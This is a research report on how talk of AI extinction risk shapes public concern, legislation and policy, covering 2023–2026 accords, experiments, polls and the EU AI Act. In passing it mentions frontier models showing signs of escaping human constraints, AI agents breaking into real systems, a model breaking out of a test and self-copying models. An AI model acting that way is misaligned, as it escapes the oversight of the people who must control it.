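The security framing therefore probably determined which tools officials used after Mythos alarmed them. It also let the administration restrict AI models without agreeing with the "doomers" it had mocked. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some industry executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

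### The language of human control in autumn 2026

*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that by September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. The result was a mild accord, which six AI companies signed with Trump on September 29. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

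The same day, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Less than a year earlier, campaigners had gathered signatures for a ban on superintelligence. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating American primacy as a national security imperative lets the administration oppose any slowdown as dangerous. This argument fits the accord well, but the same administration had forced a company to withdraw its best models in June.

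Diplomatic language moved closer to the survival framing. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. By comparison, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing, though that commitment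 was narrower and was not a treaty.

Chinese official writing also changed. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay weakens the claim that Chinese leaders would never consider restraint, but it does not bind any ministry or company.

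On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on a proposed "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so seeking the compact could delay binding rules that Parliament could pass on its own.

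The binding measure that autumn came from the competition between the United States and China. On November 19, the same month as the Shenzhen talks, an American rule took effect requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Companies that break the rule face legal penalties, but neither government has said what would happen if the other ignored the guardrails.

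## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many people who campaign on present harms, including the DAIR researchers who answered the pause letter in 2023, think that talk of extinction pushes their own concerns aside. This is called the distraction argument, and it has four steps:

1. Attention is limited. Journalists, legislators and donors can deal with only so many problems at once.
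2. Extinction is dramatic, so talk of it takes a large share of that attention.
3. Such talk makes company leaders look like the people best placed to manage the danger. It also attracts investors, who assume that anything so dangerous must be powerful.
4. Discrimination, surveillance and other present harms therefore receive less action.

Someone can accept all four steps and still believe that AI might cause extinction, because the argument is about the effects of the warnings, not whether they are true.

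Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, makes the most forceful case that talk of extinction distracts from present harms in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He argues that AI executives point to harms that have not happened yet, whereas tobacco executives decided in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. In his account, warnings about the end of civilization made those problems look small and implied that only the companies could control what they had built. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the one-sentence extinction statement and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States.

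This is good evidence that officials' language changed, but weak evidence of a corporate strategy. Kayser-Bril infers the companies' motives and doubts that they coordinated. He relies on the pause letter, which the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign. The AI Act became law in 2024 with its rules on hiring, credit and policing. The Commission did not propose delaying many of those rules until November 2025, and its main argument was competitiveness.

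*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument from opinion pieces and interviews, and finds it largely unsupported. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the team is not neutral, but its objections are reasonable. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than talk of extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products while playing down the dangers, so AI executives' prominence probably comes from their wealth and power rather than from warnings about extinction. The team concedes that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

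### Public concern and news coverage

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

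Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short lead texts. One group read only about catastrophic threats, another only about present harms such as discrimination or misinformation, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

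The table shows how much the catastrophic headlines changed these ratings. "Significant" means the result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and a dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no result.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
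| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe without making them consistently less worried about present harms. The only result that supports the distraction argument is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against 0.05). The fall did not recur in the larger Study 3, and a rough calculation from that study's figures suggests that any real fall is unlikely to exceed 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Participants in Study 3 also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

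The experiments therefore rule out a large, immediate loss of concern among people who have just read about extinction. They cannot show how years of such headlines affect people, or how officials set agendas and budgets and decide whom to meet. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, whereas a legislature has to choose which bill to debate. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

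Extinction does not dominate the news either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 articles about AI's negative effects, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job loss and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2% covered existential risks. These figures are approximate because the sample included only freely available English-language articles and the model often chose different categories from the human coders, but these problems are unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

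Total attention to AI risks has also grown. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles about AI risks of all kinds rose from 0.31% of the Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. With that much growth, present harms could get a smaller share of the coverage and still get far more coverage than before. Some of the new coverage is too vague to help any camp. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release, and that more of them mentioned "AI risks" without saying which. The distraction argument is therefore probably wrong about public attention.

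### The Bletchley summit

The argument is stronger when it concerns officials. In June 2023, as Britain prepared to host the first global AI summit, Nature published an editorial headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors thought that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race one another, attracted investment and weakened the case for regulation. They also objected that it let a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. They asked for the summit to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes this request with exasperation.

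At the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable advances in its capabilities, and loss of control. The fourth covered its effects on society, including elections and discrimination. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organizations and experts wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, calling it "a missed opportunity". According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), they considered it a closed-door event that paid too much attention to speculative risks. In the letter, which Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* also quotes, they complained that the government had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI.

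The government replied to such criticism that it did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, but that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with them. This is a fair reason for the choice of topics, since no country can handle a runaway system alone, but a poor one for leaving out unions and civil-rights groups, whose members would also have to live with the summit's decisions.

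In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the attention to extinction. He accuses Nature's editors of forgetting a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real chance at about 1 in 100. Price thinks a threat to the whole species calls for a much stricter standard. He also considers it reckless of Nature to call leading scientists' concerns "fearmongering". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) made part of this case before the summit.

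Price's rule is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore extinction because it is uncertain, but it does not determine how a two-day summit should divide its time. Price himself recommends bringing together people who work on short-term and long-term risks, which is close to what the summit's critics wanted.

The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of an official agenda on AI risk devoted mostly to frontier dangers. The government said that others would deal with present harms, so the charge of distraction depends on whether legislators then neglected those harms.

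### What legislators worked on

In the United States, talk of extinction mostly did not distract from present harms. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorted 210 state bills from 2025 that could affect companies. Frontier models accounted for 2.9% and AI safety for 5.4%, compared with 11.7% for automated decisions in high-risk areas, 9.6% for employment and 8.8% for health. In a wider count, MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) found that 301 of 1,080 AI bills addressed deepfakes and that 68 of those became law.

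Bills on catastrophic risk then became more common. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists six more states that took them up in 2026. Duball and White (2026) report in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* that Illinois legislators approved a frontier AI bill with annual outside audits. But legislators continued to address present harms. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, describes chatbots, children and high-risk uses as the focus of that year's sessions in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

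U.S. federal documents also show neglect of present harms, but talk of extinction is an unlikely cause. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Only 36 mentioned inequality and worse jobs, and 21 mentioned the concentration of power. But only 38 mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the category closest to the survival framing, while 87 mentioned discrimination and 123 mentioned dangerous capabilities. Security weaknesses in AI systems appeared in 332 documents, and national security in 415. If another subject crowded out economic harms in Washington, it was more plausibly security than extinction. Security also displaced fairness in the work of the British and American AI institutes in 2025.

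These counts cannot show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might, for example, have passed a bill on biased hiring. Still, the evidence suggests that talk of extinction affected the agenda of an important summit without reducing legislative work on present harms.

### Grants, investment and incumbent companies

Major donors kept funding groups that work on present harms in 2023, when talk of extinction first became widespread. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics organizations, and individual grants support this claim. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The same month it gave DAIR $1.1 million. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for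 AI work in the public interest. But these are a few grants from a single year, so they cannot rule out a slower shift in donors' priorities.

Critics also claim that fear of extinction benefits the companies already in the lead, but they disagree about how. On the left, Kayser-Bril and Nature's editors say it helps these companies avoid binding rules. Advocates of faster development say it helps them obtain rules that only they can afford to follow. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen compared AI chief executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, because licensing would protect their companies from startups and open-source rivals. Leading companies will resist binding rules if the critics on the left are correct, and seek them if Andreessen is.

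OpenAI's record partly supports both views. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, which fits Andreessen's version. But in 2022 the company had lobbied European officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk, and in 2024 it opposed California's bill on catastrophic risk. Google and Meta also opposed that bill. Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments, and in 2025 endorsed a milder California law on frontier models. The pattern fits companies that accept general talk of regulation more readily than specific duties. Anthropic is a partial exception, though the rules it backed were fairly close to what it already did.

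*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) challenges the executives' sincerity. It argues that if they believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments. But competition between companies could also explain why executives who believed this would carry on. OpenAI's alleged conduct fits poorly with the idea that companies want as much alarm as possible. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers accused the company of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks.

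Companies can also use the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was skeptical of futuristic predictions. That position suited Meta, which opposed rules on catastrophic risk, just as talk of extinction can suit a company that would rather not discuss bias. Whether an argument helps a company is therefore a poor guide to whether it is true.

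The warnings about extinction probably helped company heads get governments to listen to them. There is little evidence that the warnings brought in much of the investment, and they did not protect Anthropic from the export controls of June 2026.

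## Which framings move the public and legislators to act

Hoes and Gilardi measured how worried people were about AI, but worry puts little pressure on legislators until people act on it, such as by signing a petition or voting. Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, described a "mobilization gap" between concern and action in a proposal on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to fund.

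*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which about 60% of people worry about losing control of AI. But when surveys ask people to name important problems, they rank AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Geoffrey Hinton's warning about the end of humanity did not start a movement, and Waging Nonviolence (2025) observed that news coverage moved on to other topics. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people.

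### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues looked for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. People had to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale would have let them call every message persuasive.

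Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay most attention to what affects their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI.

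The four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they openly argue in their paper for mobilizing the public. Their bias doesn't obviously favor this result, though. They take extinction seriously and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, yet their test counted against that message.

A more serious limitation is that the method ranks messages only against each other, so even the top message could be too weak to get anyone to a meeting. One badly worded message can also drag down the score of a theme that has only three messages. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected that worry to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

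### Environmental harm and anger

Social Change Lab's randomized trial of March 2026 came closer to measuring action. The lab registered its plans in advance and tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults. On its index of willingness to act, arguments about environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

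The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scored each argument relative to the strongest one. If so, a score of 14 means that an argument had about 14% of the strongest argument's effect, not that 14% of people would act. For example, if the strongest argument raised petition-signing by 14 percentage points, an argument that raised it by two points would score 14. The order in the middle of the ranking is also uncertain. The lab proposed giving each argument to a separate group, and with 11 arguments each group would have had about 300 people. In groups of that size, differences of less than about seven percentage points in petition-signing are hard to distinguish from chance.

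The lab's own account, in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), urges climate organizers and funders to fight data centers. The result suits one of the lab's recent donors, the Climate Emergency Fund, which has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups working on data centers and AI. Registering the plans in advance gives some protection against this conflict of interest because it makes it harder for researchers to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

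Extinction came last in both studies, which were done in two countries with different methods. This is fairly good evidence that a short written warning about extinction does little to get the general public to act. Jobs came first in one study but well behind environmental harm in the other. The two studies can't show which message is best, because Trippenbach and colleagues did not include an environmental theme and Social Change Lab did not test harm to children as a separate argument.

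Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action in the British trial, ahead of fear and anxiety. But the lab assigned arguments at random, not emotions, so the association may only reflect that people already inclined to protest anger more easily. Another experiment, on 1,200 Americans, varied the emotional tone of warnings about existential risk. A fearful tone raised people's sense of the risk most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A hopeful tone increased support for regulation most, partly because it made people think regulation would work.

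### Stated preferences and real behavior

People are poor judges of what will move them to act. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes research in which people said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them. But when the researchers tested messages on 350,000 Facebook users, urgent instructions and pictures of nearby floods worked better. This weakens the findings of Trippenbach and colleagues, whose participants judged messages without having to act on them. Social Change Lab's petition is a better measure, although signing a petition during a survey takes far less effort than attending a council meeting.

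A message's effect also depends on how it presents the danger. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a test of several stories about AI harms. The most compelling was about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. Campaigners who fear a catastrophe may therefore be able to make up for the lack of real victims by describing one person it could kill.

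Naming a culprit seems to help too. *UK Compass* draws on a December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights of 2,911 British adults, who rated five policy messages moment by moment from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring messages all named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages without a responsible party or a plan scored well at first but lost appeal once people had thought about them. Five messages are too few to isolate the cause, but the result agrees with Cress and Snow's finding about clear diagnoses and remedies in homelessness campaigns.

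### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

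Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger also put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI.

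View counts on X measure attention, and one person can account for several views, so they do not necessarily contradict the message tests. Besides describing a danger, Coxon named two companies, accused them of recklessness and gave up his job, and a senior colleague confirmed much of what he said. His posts therefore gave readers someone to blame and a reason to be angry, which an anonymous paragraph about extinction does not. They also came after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into real systems. Nobody can tell from this one case whether the messenger, the accusation, the danger or the timing mattered most.

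Critics offered other descriptions within days. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that a figure like 10% sounds like an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) reported that security experts saw the year's incidents as a reason for tighter oversight, not panic.

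Three weeks after Coxon's resignation, Trump and six AI companies signed their voluntary safety accord. The resignation may have added urgency, but it cannot have started that process, because officials had been planning guardrails for months. The clearest response came from Amodei, who published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the essay.

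### The September polls

Three national polls that month found widespread fear of AI. Landymore describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Some 17% were almost certain that it could, while 22% saw a very small chance or none. Differences between Trump and Harris voters were fairly small. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published September 30, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

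These answers don't show that most people expect extinction, because someone can agree that a thing "could potentially" happen without thinking it likely. Only 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, the danger that the survival framing is mostly about.

Support for halting AI development depended on the options pollsters offered. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until experts could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted companies to slow down. CBS News also found that people wanted to slow development but not stop it.

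It is harder to say whether fear has grown. In September, Quinnipiac repeated one question from March 2026, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 53%, little changed from March despite the July break-ins and Coxon's resignation. But a question about daily life could miss a rise in fear of extinction.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) collects results from older polls that asked about extinction in the exact words of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. The two groups are too different for these results to show a change over time. The 70% also shouldn't be compared with Quinnipiac's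 73%, because agreeing that a risk should be a priority is different from being concerned about it.

*UK Compass* makes a similar mistake when it presents its finding that 85% of people want stronger AI laws as the latest point on a rising line. The earlier points, 62% in 2023 and 72% in 2024/25, come from a repeated survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes and are reasonable evidence that support for regulation grew. The 85% comes from a different survey that asked people to choose between stronger laws and voluntary guidelines, so the question may explain part of the further rise.

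### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares measured the effect of a longer argument for the survival framing. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who works in the physics department, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. People answered the same anonymous survey questions before and after.

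Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the shift, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The shift was largest among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine of whom raised their estimate and none of whom lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

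The main weakness is that people who spend an evening on a talk with that title are already interested in the subject. Their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. There was no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk. The results suggest that an hour of discussion can persuade some willing newcomers that the risk is higher than they thought. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone acted on it afterwards.

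### When people hear both sides

Most of these tests gave people only warnings about AI, but in politics opponents respond with their own arguments. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments that imitated this kind of debate. In one, participants considered a proposal to limit urban growth. Some read a single argument, such as one about protecting open space or the economic cost, and others read opposing arguments together. Chong and Druckman had checked beforehand which arguments people found strong.

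A strong argument moved opinion when people heard it alone. When people heard strong arguments from both sides, the arguments largely canceled each other out, and people stayed closer to the values they already held. A weak argument could backfire when people heard it beside a strong one from the other side. Repeating an argument had little additional effect.

In a later study (2010), Chong and Druckman separated the opposing messages by days or weeks. People tended to side with the most recent message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Those who had formed a firm opinion when they first heard about the issue were harder to persuade.

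A message that wins a one-sided test may therefore do much worse in a campaign. Opponents will answer an argument about a data center's water use with promises of jobs and tax revenue, and an argument about job loss with predictions of growth. Supporters of AI also test messages. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), based partly on a randomized test with 2,004 British adults, found that modest promises of shorter waits and better care in the health service persuaded people more than dramatic visions of change. Concrete, familiar messages thus seem to help both sides, which reduces the advantage campaigners expect from them.

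Warnings of extinction draw different replies, including that they are marketing. In Politico's poll, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt. Most did not, so this reply may be less persuasive than its frequent use suggests. The argument that China will build the technology anyway could be stronger, because even people who believe the warnings can accept it.

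*UK Compass* asked people to choose between two rival framings of AI regulation. Even among supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, a majority preferred the framing about reining in billionaires' power over technology to the pro-business one. This comparison is more useful than another rating of a single framing. But the survey's own writers chose the pro-business wording, and a company with a large advertising budget would probably find a more persuasive version.

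### What legislators respond to

Legislators hear from lobbyists, experts and constituents, so a message that fails with the public might still work on them. In a field experiment published in 2023, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff worked with an AI policy organization to email 7,355 American state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI and others provided expert information. The Schiffs measured engagement, such as whether recipients followed the links. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information, even on such a technical subject.

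This large test measured officeholders' actual behavior, so it is more informative than asking legislators what persuades them. But it measured only the first step, since a legislator or an assistant can follow a link in an email without the legislator sponsoring a bill. The result is also more useful for deciding how to present a case than for deciding which danger to emphasize. An advocate can tell a story about a man police wrongly arrested or about a model that broke out of a test, and can support either with expert evidence.

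Warnings of extinction can reach legislators. The British group ControlAI used them to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly, with a team of three people. PauseAI's 300 protesters were a tiny part of the British public. A small group can brief politicians one at a time and answer their objections, which it cannot do with millions of voters. But nobody knows how many parliamentarians would have signed after a briefing on jobs or children, and politicians give up little by declaring support. At the end of November 2026 the government was still putting off an AI bill.

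In a 2024 paper, Daniel Schiff studied the slower route to legislators, through public opinion. He compared about five million tweets about AI from the public with messages about AI from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2020. He sorted the messages by whether they discussed AI's economic, geopolitical or ethical aspects, then tested whether the public's messages changed before the politicians' did. Public attention to AI tended to lead attention in Congress. But when he looked at the three subjects separately, the public appeared to influence politicians only when it discussed the economy.

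This lends some support to campaigners who prefer to talk about jobs and household costs, and is discouraging for those who rely on fairness. The evidence is modest because Twitter users do not represent voters, and a news event can prompt the public to post before politicians do. The data also end two years before ChatGPT, when few Americans had used a chatbot and hardly any politician expected to lose an election over AI.

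## How framings joined and split supporters of AI laws in Europe and California

Surveys and petitions can show which descriptions of AI move people, but legislators have to turn those descriptions into duties, thresholds and penalties. Groups that shared a slogan may then find that they want different laws. The European Union's AI Act and two Californian bills on frontier AI all drew support from people who disagreed about the dangers of AI.

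### A product-safety law that protects rights

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave several audiences a reason to back it. The Commission's press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), promised to make Europe "the global hub for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" by protecting safety and fundamental rights while increasing investment and use. The proposal's first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, puts the internal market ahead of health, safety and rights because the EU can harmonize rules for selling products across its member states far more easily than it can legislate on rights as such. The Commission therefore wrote a law about dangerous products and counted discrimination among the dangers.

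The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and classed others as high-risk, including uses in hiring, credit, education, policing and migration. The seller of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, document how it worked, make human oversight possible and check that it met the rules before putting it on the market.

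Boine describes the high-risk list as a catalogue of algorithmic scandals from the preceding years. Amazon's hiring tool had marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The Dutch tax authority's software had wrongly flagged thousands of families, most of them with dual nationality, as benefit cheats. Digital-rights campaigners wanted the law to go further. EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021) built on the network's earlier call for a ban on biometric mass surveillance.

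### General-purpose models and "systemic risk"

Sorting AI by use left a gap for language models, because the same model can draft a cover letter, a diagnosis or a phishing email. The Future of Life Institute had argued since 2021 that the law should cover such general-purpose models. In Boine's account, the question became urgent when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Policymakers had little time and little evidence of specific harms, so they relied on the AI safety community, which had followed OpenAI for years.

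The dates only partly fit this account. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted a position that covered general-purpose systems on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The position had taken months to draft, so the subject was already on the agenda when ChatGPT made it urgent. The Council, Parliament and Commission began final negotiations in June 2023, which gave them more time than Boine suggests.

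Like the safety community, the AI Now Institute wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models. Its April 2023 brief, with more than fifty signatories including Timnit Gebru, argued that developers should answer for flaws in their models instead of passing responsibility to the businesses that used them. Two weeks earlier Gebru and her co-authors had attacked the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, but both sides were now asking for the same extension of the Act. In June Parliament voted to make every developer of a foundation model, its term for these systems, reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy.

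France, Germany and Italy then objected in a joint paper in November 2023. They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself, and proposed codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. They worried about Europe's few challengers to the American laboratories, including Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in Paris, which had a former French digital minister, Cédric O, as an adviser. Their main concern was competitiveness, but they appealed to the principle behind the 2021 proposal, that the risk of AI lies in its use.

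Negotiators agreed that December to keep binding rules but narrow them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, every developer of a general-purpose model must provide technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, mitigate risks, report incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. The Act presumes this risk when training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The three governments got a code of practice, which supplies the details, but the duties themselves are binding.

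Boine argues that the Act combines incompatible ideas of AI. In the high-risk list, AI is software that makes decisions about people, and the harm is discrimination or the loss of a right. The 10^25 threshold is based on the idea that AI is a general capability that becomes more dangerous as it grows. It relies on the scaling laws, a 2020 finding by OpenAI researchers that language models improve predictably with more data, parameters and computing power. A small hiring program can therefore be high-risk under one chapter even though it falls far below the threshold in another.

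But Boine also grants that the two ideas are "not necessarily incompatible", and the Act's explanation of systemic risk supports her by listing help with biological weapons, models that copy themselves and loss of human control alongside harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. Her better evidence is companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which neither idea covers. They run on models well below the threshold, and companionship is not on the high-risk list, although a 14-year-old died by suicide after forming a relationship with a Character.AI persona. The gap is smaller than she implies, because the Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm.

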